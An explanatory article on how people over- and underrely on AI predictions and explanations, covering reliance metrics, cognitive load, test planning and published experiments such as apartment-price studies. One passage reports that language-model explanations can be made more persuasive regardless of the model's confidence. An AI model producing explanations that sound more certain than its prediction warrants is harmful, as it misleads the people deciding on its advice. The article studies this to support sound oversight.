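# When AI explanations overload their users: overreliance, underreliance and how much to explain

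## How people use AI predictions and explanations, and how that goes wrong

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. Organisations have adopted it for medical diagnosis, hiring, loan assessment and predicting reoffending (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022, *When Do XAI Methods Work?*). The main part of the advice is a prediction, which is the answer, score or recommendation the system gives for that case. Many systems add an explanation, meaning anything shown to tell the user why the AI gave its prediction. The user receives both through the explanation interface, which is a screen or text. Researchers who build and test these explanations call their field explainable AI, or XAI.

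In an invented example, a bank's loan officer opens an application from someone who earns £30,000 a year and wants to borrow £12,000 over three years. The applicant has worked for one employer for six years and missed a card payment last spring. The screen also shows a risk score of 71 out of 100, where a higher score means default is more likely. The bank's cut-off is 60, so the score is in effect a recommendation to decline. A panel below the score explains it. The officer can approve or decline the loan, and she has thirty more applications to review that day.

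Several experiments have used screens much like hers. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan requests, each described by eleven attributes. Most participants also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its test accuracy of about 83%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) ran a lending pilot with 121 people and six attributes. Neither team recruited loan officers, which is normal for the field. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 had tested novices.

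### What an explanation looks like on the screen

The officer's panel could take any of these forms.

| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Average applicant 50; income +14; missed payment +11; loan size +4; six years in one job −8; score 71 |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier applicants with nearly the same income, debts and job history, and the AI's prediction for each |
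| Counterfactual | "With an income of £38,000 and all else equal, the score would have been 58." |
| Written reason | "The income is low for a loan of this size, and the applicant missed a payment last spring. Six years with one employer reduce the risk a little." |

Feature-based explanations show how much each input counted towards a prediction, and the most common kind is feature weights. Cau and Spano calculated theirs with SHAP, which divides a single prediction among its inputs, and showed them in a bar chart. Purple bars marked inputs that pushed towards rejection, green bars marked those that pushed towards acceptance, and longer bars meant a stronger push. Jakubik and colleagues showed weights that described the model as a whole and summed to 100%, so the same figures appeared beside every applicant. The officer could learn from weights like those that income usually matters a great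 deal, but not why this applicant scored 71.

To show similar past cases, Cau and Spano picked the three applicants in the training data who most resembled the current one and highlighted the values that differed. Beside each one, they showed the AI's prediction for that person. If the AI would have rejected all three too, the officer learns that the model is consistent, but not that its predictions are correct. Showing her whether those three people had repaid would give her better evidence. The same experiment also tested if-then rules, with figures for how reliably each rule predicts the model's output and how many cases it covers.

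The counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual changes some inputs, ideally as little as possible, holds the rest constant and gives the score that would have resulted. One refusal can have many counterfactuals. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) lists several for a single loan from the lending platform Lending Club, and Cau and Spano showed three at a time.

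Wachter and colleagues were thinking of applicants who want to contest a refusal or know what to change before trying again. The loan officer wants to know whether 71 is a sensible score for this person. A counterfactual helps answer that only indirectly, because it describes how the model behaves and would be just as accurate if the model were badly wrong about the world. Participants in Cau and Spano's study also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature weights.

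Written reasons used to come from templates. In a credit-approval demonstration in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), an applicant called Mary receives a refusal, three factors she needs to improve and the one to improve first. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write a new paragraph for every case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write explanations at three levels of persuasiveness. They point out that a language model can vary how convincing its explanation is independently of its confidence in the prediction. The paragraph under a score of 71 could therefore sound as certain as the one under a 98.

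### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

AI advice is imperfect, so someone has to judge when to follow it; Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build their account of reliance on that fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the possible outcomes in a two-by-two figure, which takes this form:

| | User accepts the prediction | User rejects the prediction |
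|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting the AI's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or disregarding the prediction when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls overreliance "detrimental adherence" and underreliance "detrimental overriding". It calls accepting a right prediction "correct adherence" and rejecting a wrong one "corrective overriding".

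If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the recommendation to decline is wrong, and the officer overrelies on it if she declines. The bank will never find out, because it sees repayment only on loans it makes. Jakubik and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with real decisions, and it is one reason researchers work with old cases whose outcomes they already know.

The table also doesn't show how the user reached the decision. If an officer accepts every prediction from a very accurate system, her decisions will fall mostly in the top left cell, but Raees and Papangelis would not call her reliance appropriate, because she is merely complying. They reserve the term for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Counting how often she accepts the AI's predictions doesn't show whether her reliance is appropriate either. Jakubik and colleagues calculate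 that if the AI is right in two-thirds of cases and the officer accepts two-thirds of its predictions, her own accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

Reliance is also distinct from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does. The officer might think poorly of the scoring system and follow it anyway because her manager expects her to.

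Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that experiments on explanations had found overreliance more often than underreliance. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from a right AI answer, while wrong answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The two percentages have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says underreliance is understudied and may be as harmful as overreliance. In *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) include product abandonment, which can harm the system's owner, among the consequences of misplaced reliance in either direction.

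### Skipping, disregarding and misjudging

Disregard means deciding without using the explanation, the prediction or both, whether or not the user saw them. The distinction matters because disregarding the explanation and disregarding the prediction have nearly opposite consequences.

A loan officer who follows the prediction without reading the explanation sees 71 and declines the loan. Because she always follows the AI, she never underrelies on it, but she overrelies whenever it is wrong. Cau and Spano's test session had eight loan requests, and they arranged for the AI to be wrong on three, so anyone who simply followed it would have overrelied on three of the eight.

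*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some support for this pattern. Participants could consult evidence before judging an AI verdict. They agreed with the AI in 64% of the trials in which they reported not using the evidence and in 50% of those in which they did. This comparison is limited because participants chose when to look at the evidence, and agreeing with the AI is not the same as making an error. They also skipped the evidence rather than the AI's explanation, which they most often reported relying on instead. The closest equivalent for the loan officer would be reading the written reason without opening the applicant's bank statements.

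A user may also disregard both the prediction and the explanation. Suppose the officer distrusts the scoring system, ignores the whole panel and works from the application. A wrong score cannot mislead her, though she may make the same mistake unaided, and she underrelies whenever the AI is right and she decides otherwise. This is hard to see from outside, because if she declines an application that the score also favoured declining, the bank's records will show her agreeing with a prediction she never considered.

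*Adjust for Trust* (2025) attributes this behaviour to low trust and hypothesises that a supporting explanation, shown when trust is low, will lead the user to rely on the AI again. That may be optimistic, since *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which underreliance persisted even though the models gave explanations. An explanation can also do little for someone who has stopped looking at the panel.

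Finally, the officer may read the explanation carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. She may take "missed payment +11" as proof that the missed payment was serious, when the number only measures how far it moved the score, and so rely on the AI too much. She might also reject a good prediction because a harmless weight looks odd. Mishra and colleagues found a similar mistake among people judging used-car prices with an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the AI more when the screen showed that the two sources agreed, although the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether the sources agreed or not.

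Marusich and colleagues tried to keep participants from skipping the AI's written reasons by displaying the text word by word and showing the answer buttons only once it was complete. These participants followed the AI more often than those who saw only a prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. Some may still have looked away while the text appeared, but not reading seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since unread text should not change how often people agree with the AI.

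A shorter explanation panel might get an officer who skips it to start reading, but it would not help an officer who reads every word and believes it.

### Cognitive load, overload and two older ideas

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Every kind of explanation adds to it. Cau and Spano's screen added 33 values by showing three similar applicants with eleven attributes each, and it highlighted the differences to make them manageable. Information overload occurs when added information makes a person's decisions worse because they cannot process it all. To show that a heavy load amounts to overload, researchers therefore have to show that decisions got worse because of the quantity of information.

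Few studies establish why this happens. Jakubik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw the workings of an interpretable model caught fewer of its mistakes than people who worked with an opaque one. They suggest overload as the likely cause, which is reasonable but only a guess. Load also depends on more than the amount of information on the screen. Cau and Spano measured it by asking participants to rate the difficulty of each decision on a seven-point scale. Participants found counterfactuals hard to understand, yet rated decisions made with them as less difficult when the AI was right. High AI confidence also lowered the difficulty ratings, and it made people follow the AI more.

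The verification cost is the time and effort a user needs to check whether a prediction is right, as distinct from the effort of reading the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that highlighted its proposed route, which users could check by tracing it. The loan officer can read her feature weights in a few seconds and still be no closer to knowing whether the applicant will repay. To check that, she might have to call the employer. Some designs try to change how users spend their effort. Cognitive forcing makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. An on-demand explanation stays hidden until the user asks for it.

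Researchers had names for relying too much or too little on machines long before they studied explanations. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. Early work on the bias, largely in aircraft cockpits, distinguishes errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. The bias tends to grow stronger when a system has been reliable for a long time. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It often follows a visible mistake, since people forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive each other. The evidence for aversion is mixed, and in some studies people preferred the algorithm's advice.

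Raees and Papangelis connect automation bias with overreliance and algorithm aversion with underreliance. The connection is loose, because automation bias and algorithm aversion describe a person's tendency, while the cells of the two-by-two table describe what happened in a single case. An officer with neither tendency can still overrely all afternoon because she is tired and the panel is long.

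### What explanations are supposed to do

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) says that policymakers who call for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Explanations are meant to help users catch those failures. Ideally, the loan officer sees on her screen that the missed payment added 11 points, and remembers that the bank's own payment system failed that week. She subtracts the 11 points and gets 60. She then looks at the application again with the cut-off in mind, which she would have had no reason to do if she had seen only the score.

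An explanation can only help someone who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants often did not read the explanations, contrary to the researchers' assumption. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of the participants who were shown it did not follow it. The researchers concede that the instruction was well hidden, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. But participants also spent under five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. Across the whole study, their accuracy still rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterward, almost the same as the 73% they would have scored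 by copying the AI.

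## Measuring overreliance, underreliance and disregard

Researchers who work with old cases of known outcome can calculate a separate rate for each of the two errors:

Overreliance rate = wrong predictions accepted ÷ wrong predictions shown

Underreliance rate = right predictions rejected ÷ right predictions shown

Suppose three people each make the same 200 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 160 of them and wrong on 40. User A accepts 150 of the right predictions and 24 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 138 of the right predictions and 12 of the wrong ones. User C never looks at the AI and is right 70% of the time, whatever the AI predicts. In the table, C counts as accepting a prediction whenever C's own answer matches it.

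| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 160) | 150 | 138 | 112 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 40) | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 166 (83%) | 166 (83%) | 140 (70%) |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Underreliance rate | 6% | 14% | 30% |

A made 166 correct decisions by accepting 150 right predictions and rejecting 16 wrong ones. B also made 166, by accepting 138 right predictions and rejecting 28 wrong ones. Both did better than the AI's own 80%, and measuring only accuracy would show no difference between them, although A accepted twice as many of the AI's mistakes. Which of them an employer should prefer depends on whether accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a right one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance.

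A single score for appropriate reliance can hide just as much. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants rejected 37.7% of wrong predictions with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They had become slightly more willing to agree with the AI in general, which improves a combined score whenever the AI is right more often than wrong.

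### Agreement by coincidence

User C's overreliance rate is 30% only because some of C's own mistakes happened to match the AI's. C got 12 of the AI's 40 wrong cases wrong unaided, and in a yes-or-no task two wrong answers are always the same. C also disregarded all 160 right predictions, but the underreliance rate is only 30% because C reached the same answer as the AI in 112 of them.

More elaborate scores can also miss this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest accuracy possible given the share of predictions a user agreed with, then scores the user by where their actual accuracy falls in that range. B agreed with 75% of predictions, which allows an accuracy of 55% to 95%, and B's 83% is seven-tenths of the way up. C agreed with 62%, which allows 42% to 82%, and C's 70% is also seven-tenths of the way up. B, who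 weighed the AI's advice, and C, who never saw it, therefore get the same score for the quality of their reliance.

Asking users for an answer before they see the prediction solves the problem. Schemmer and colleagues use these first answers to define two measures, and they leave out every case in which the first answer already matches the prediction, because nobody can tell there whether the user relied on the AI:

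Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right prediction ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the prediction right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the prediction wrong

Suppose A and B, working alone, would have given the same first answers as C. All three would then initially disagree with the AI in 76 cases. The AI is right in 48 of these and the user in 28. The last row shows the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer.

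| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right prediction (of 48) | 38 | 26 | 0 |
| Kept a correct answer (of 28) | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| RAIR | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| RSR | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 66% | 34% | 0% |

C's RAIR of zero now shows that C disregarded the AI. B was never misled, since B would have answered all 12 of those wrong cases incorrectly without the AI. Only A changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

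Researchers can get similar information from a group that works without the AI. If people in that group are right 70% of the time, they will match 30% of the AI's wrong predictions by coincidence, and researchers can subtract that from the overreliance rate of the people who saw the AI. A's 60% is 30 points above coincidence, and B's 30% equals it. The subtraction works for averages and can't classify a single decision, but without a first answer or a no-AI group, researchers can't tell how much of the overreliance they measure is real.

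Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who answer before seeing the AI's prediction may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions involve no separate human judgement beforehand. Asking for an answer first is also a standard form of cognitive forcing, so it changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a procedure with two or more steps, so most of that evidence describes people who had already committed to an answer. An interface that shows the prediction straight away may produce more overreliance than those studies suggest, and the no-AI group is the better choice for measuring it.

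### What the two relative measures found, and how definitions differ

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's prediction, and half also saw the words that had counted most towards it. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

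They read the high RSR in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but their own figures make that doubtful. Those participants kept a correct first answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and an incorrect one 70.4% of the time when the AI was right, so they were mostly keeping their answers regardless of the advice. With explanations, the two figures were 69.5% and 61.1%, which is at least some sign that participants distinguished right advice from wrong. Each measure is hard to interpret without the other.

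Readers comparing studies also need to check the denominator each one uses. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review counts overreliance only when a user abandons a correct first answer, and divides by all initial disagreements. That formula gives A a rate of 12 out of 76, or 16%, compared with 60% under the formula at the start of this section. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists the possible combinations of first answer, prediction and final answer, some of which are labelled differently under different definitions. Under the traditional definition, someone who starts wrong, sees a wrong prediction and stays wrong has overrelied, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the terms to overall behaviour, so a user overrelies by agreeing with the AI more often than it is right and underrelies by agreeing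 less often. By this measure A overrelies and B underrelies, but the result doesn't show the errors each made in the other direction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) rightly calls appropriate reliance poorly defined in the literature.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the user moved. If u1 is the user's first estimate, m the AI's prediction and u2 the final estimate, then:

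Weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

A loan officer who puts an applicant's risk at 51, sees the AI's 71 and settles on 56 has moved 5 points out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. Zero means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the prediction. The measure suits tasks such as the apartment-price experiments in the next section. It has no value when the first estimate equals the prediction, and because it ignores direction, an officer who moved from 51 down to 46 would also score 0.25. It also takes no account of whether the AI was right. A high weight on a bad prediction is overreliance, and a high weight on a good one is what the designer wanted. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would leave an unmoved user dividing by zero.)

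### Good bets that turn out wrong

All the reliance rates above score an acceptance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this ignores how likely the AI was to be right when the person decided. Accepting a prediction that has a 90% chance of being right is a good decision, even in the one case in ten where it is wrong.

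They also point out a contradiction in published results. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the AI more. But researchers who count the errors in these experiments find that most of the loss comes from people accepting the AI's wrong predictions, which suggests they should follow it less.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by splitting the loss into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom when it disagrees with the user, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To calculate them, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's prediction, and who chooses the answer with the better expected outcome whenever the two differ. They then ask how well it would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often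 as the real user did.

An ideal decision-maker who settled all 76 disagreements correctly would get 188 of the 200 decisions right, missing only the 12 on which the user and the AI were both wrong. A and B each got 166 right, 22 fewer than the ideal. A followed the AI in 50 disagreements, close to the ideal 48. Someone who also followed it 50 times but chose the best cases to do so would get 186 right, so 2 of A's 22 lost decisions are reliance loss and the other 20 are discrimination loss. B followed the AI in 26 disagreements, and the AI was right in all of them, so all 22 of B's lost decisions are reliance loss.

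Users with the same accuracy may therefore need different help. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy could see how it performed on past cases, and that people who fail to pick the right cases might benefit from cognitive forcing, better incentives or better explanations. B may need only to learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, which would help A very little. To use the method, researchers must have the users' own answers and must estimate how much the case information could reveal, since real loan files seldom settle every disagreement.

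### Signs that users skipped the explanation

Researchers can tell from people's first answers whether the prediction changed their minds, but not whether they read the explanation. Studies therefore also record what people do at the screen and how hard they found the work.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | How long the explanation stayed on the screen | Whether the user was looking at it |
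| Clicks and scrolling | Whether the user opened an explanation or reached its end | Whether the user read it; a panel that is always visible needs no click |
| Eye tracking | Where the user's eyes rested, and for how long | Whether the user understood or believed what was there |
| Response time | How long the user took to decide | Whether a slow decision came from checking, confusion or a phone call |
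| NASA-TLX questionnaire | The user's own rating of the workload | Which part of the screen caused it |

Reading time is stronger evidence that someone didn't read an explanation than that they did. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 100-word written reason takes around 25 seconds. An officer who decides after four seconds has not read it, but one who takes 25 seconds may have been looking at the bank statements instead. Timing is less useful when the explanation is a bar chart of feature weights, because an experienced user can take it in at a glance.

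In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in ordinary mouse and keyboard activity. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors and scored overreliance mainly by how many of the errors remained in the finished work. When planning a trip, people who overrelied heavily typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied little did so one to three times, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and tended to begin by scrolling through the task.

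A long pause may not mean that a user is thinking carefully. In a ranking task studied by Liu and colleagues, a small group of participants sat idle for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted the chatbot's answer anyway. The analysis was exploratory. It found 154 clusters of behaviour, of which 54 met the researchers' criteria for reliability, and 18 of those were linked to clearly high or low overreliance. Frequent pasting may also be a sign of running out of time. Logs like these could help a designer decide which sessions to examine, but they are too weak as evidence for scoring individual users.

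Changing what people see gives stronger evidence of disregard. If half the participants see a right prediction for a case and half see a wrong one, and both halves decide the same way, the prediction had no influence. Researchers can also test explanations by changing their content while keeping the prediction fixed, much as Spillner and colleagues did with their hidden instruction. If decisions stay the same, participants may have skipped the explanation or read it and found it irrelevant. Asking them afterwards what it said would help to show which.

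### Measuring cognitive load

NASA-TLX is the best-known workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. The ratings cover the whole task, so researchers can attribute load to the explanation only by comparing groups who did the same work with different explanations. A worse problem for studying overload is that a user who copes with a long explanation by ignoring it may truthfully report that the work was easy.

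Physical measures of workload don't rely on self-report. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. EEG can track changes in workload during a decision, but it requires laboratory equipment and cannot by itself separate the effort of reading an explanation from the effort of judging the case.

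Response time and load ratings are most useful alongside the error rates, since a heavy load counts as overload only if decisions get worse. If load ratings fall while overreliance rises, users may have stopped reading the explanations.

### Reliance when there is no single prediction to accept

The formulas so far assume that the AI gives one answer and the user takes it or leaves it. A programmer who works with an AI tool for an afternoon makes no such choice. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work such a user hands over:

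Offloading score = (steps needed without AI − steps taken with AI) ÷ steps needed without AI

A programmer who took 12 steps to finish a job that would have needed 20 has a score of 0.4. Software reconstructs the programmer's steps from screenshots, keystrokes and clicks. Nobody can observe the steps the programmer would have taken alone, so the method estimates them for an average user. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these estimated steps at least moderately plausible.

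To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application, because earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time. The average score was 0.451 with the short limit and 0.308 with the long one, a statistically significant difference. NASA-TLX workload ratings hardly differed, at 3.63 and 3.56, perhaps because developers under pressure passed the extra load to the AI. Developers kept 15.2% of the AI-written code with the short limit and 5.2% with the long one, a difference that narrowly missed significance. With only 20 people in each group, missing significance is a poor reason to dismiss this simpler measure.

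A high offloading score does not necessarily mean that a developer overrelied on the AI. Developers who offloaded more generally remembered less about how their own programs worked, but some scored fairly high on both offloading and memory because they had used the AI to learn. Whether a developer relied on it too much depends on what the employer wants. If someone else has to maintain the program next year, the developer's memory of it may matter a good deal.

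### Planning a test

Suppose the loan officer's bank thinks her explanation panel is too long and wants to know whether a shorter one would reduce overreliance. It could assign officers at random to four groups:

- the application alone;
- the application and the prediction;
- the application, the prediction and the current explanation;
- the application, the prediction and the shorter explanation.

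The group without AI shows how often people's decisions match the AI's predictions by coincidence, and whether the AI helps at all. Comparing the prediction-only group with the current panel shows the effect of having an explanation, and comparing the two panels answers the bank's question. If the bank tested only the panels, it might choose the better one without learning that both are worse than no explanation.

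The officers should face a normal workload, because an explanation that is manageable for three applications may not be for thirty. The bank also needs to know how fatigue and time pressure affect the officers. If the AI is right on 80% of thirty applications, each officer will see six wrong predictions, and only those six can reveal overreliance.

Showing participants more wrong predictions than the AI would normally make produces data quickly, but participants may notice the errors and become warier than they would be at work. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, used an AI with an accuracy of 86% but chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The wrong predictions should also be mistakes that the real system makes, and different officers should see different ones. Otherwise the result may depend on half a dozen unusual applications.

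### How many people the test needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45%. It accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that if the fall is real, four out of five such tests would detect it.

1. The difference to detect is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and its square is 0.0225. Because of the square, halving the difference would require roughly four times as many decisions.
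2. Yes-or-no outcomes vary by chance, and the variance of each rate is the rate times one minus the rate. That gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, or 0.4875 together.
3. The 5% risk corresponds to 1.96 on the normal curve and the 80% power to 0.84. Their sum, squared, is about 7.85.
4. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.4875 and dividing by 0.0225 gives about 170 independent decisions per group, all of them on wrong predictions.
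5. Six decisions by the same officer are not independent, since someone who accepts one wrong prediction is likelier to accept another. With a correlation of 0.3 between decisions by the same person, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5, to 425.
6. At six wrong predictions each, 425 decisions require about 71 people per group.

The correlation is a guess until a pilot study provides a better estimate. If it were 0.5, the test would need about 100 officers per group. Giving each officer more cases does little to reduce the number of officers needed. With twelve wrong predictions each and a correlation of 0.3, the number per group falls only from 71 to 61, and no number of cases would bring it below 51. The analysis also has to account for which decisions came from the same officer, because treating all 425 as independent would make chance differences look real.

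Each officer would also judge 24 right predictions. By the same calculation, detecting a rise in underreliance from 6% to 14% takes about 72 people per group, so the same test would be just about large enough to show whether the shorter panel had reduced overreliance by increasing underreliance. If the bank measured RSR instead, it could use only the wrong predictions for which an officer's first answer was correct. With first answers right 70% of the time, that leaves about four predictions per officer, and detecting the same fifteen-point change would take about 80 people per group.

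### Artificial tasks, paid attention and trust questionnaires

Few published tests resemble the bank's. Most use novices, and 7 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants working alone judged about 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, barely better than chance. People who know so little about a task are unlikely to notice a bad explanation. A loan officer has more knowledge to check explanations against but may have less patience with being told what she already knows, so explanations could help her more or less than they help novices. Tasks also differ in how hard it is to check the AI's answer, so results from the maze experiments may not hold for loans.

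Experiments also give participants incentives to concentrate. Schemmer and colleagues paid 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for every correct decision, and Liu and colleagues warned participants that they might earn less if they did not take the work seriously. If those conditions encourage reading, laboratory studies will underestimate how often people skip explanations at work. Some online participants have the opposite incentive and rush to finish. Researchers often remove anyone who answers too fast or fails an attention check, which is sensible when studying how an explanation affects people who read it. But a study of disregard should report its findings with those people included, because removing them discards the behavior being measured.

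Trust questionnaires are easy to add, but they are a poor substitute for counting decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found almost the same trust with explanations (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without them (4.45), even though RAIR rose by nine points in the same experiment. If the bank had relied on the questionnaire, it would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

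## Experiments in which more information made AI errors harder to catch

A test of information overload has to vary the amount of explanation while keeping the AI's predictions the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments close to this design, with 3,800 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

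### An apartment with three bathrooms

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

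The display varied in two ways. The model used either two of those facts or all eight, and the screen either showed its coefficients or presented it as a black box. The coefficients are the dollar amounts by which the model multiplies each fact, so they are a feature-based explanation from which a reader can recalculate the price. The whole two-feature model was:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

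The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. With one exception, described below, participants who saw eight coefficients therefore received the same advice as participants who saw none, and any difference in their answers came from the display. Another group worked without a model.

In Experiment 1, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten new apartments were ordinary. The researchers invented the last one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers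 were confident that $1.5 million was far too much. Participants who stayed close to that figure were overrelying on the model.

The researchers expected visible coefficients to help people notice the mistake. They had found the weakness themselves by seeing how much the model added to its predicted price for another bathroom, and had designed the apartment to exploit it. Participants in two of the groups could see the same coefficient.

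### Too much reliance on the odd apartment

In Experiment 1, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its inflated price less than people who saw the model as a black box (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect). Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new people and found the same result (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). It divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere.

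The eleventh apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the models priced it at $1.1 million and $1.2 million. It was the only apartment for which their rounded predictions differed. Participants who could see the coefficients again made larger errors, in both Experiment 1 (p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (p = 0.008). Participants who had no model came closer to the true price than those who had one.

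These are the averages from Experiment 1:

| | Two coefficients visible | Eight coefficients visible | Two features, black box | Eight features, black box | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Departure from the model, ordinary apartments | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in estimating the price, ordinary apartments | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
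| Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | $1.48m | $1.38m | $1.36m | $1.25m | – |

### Too little reliance on the ordinary ones

On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. The model's average error was about $180,000, judging by the prices in the paper's appendix, while every group that used it had an average error of at least $232,000. Participants' adjustments made the predictions worse on average, which is a mild form of underreliance, since the model was closer to the truth than they were but not exactly right.

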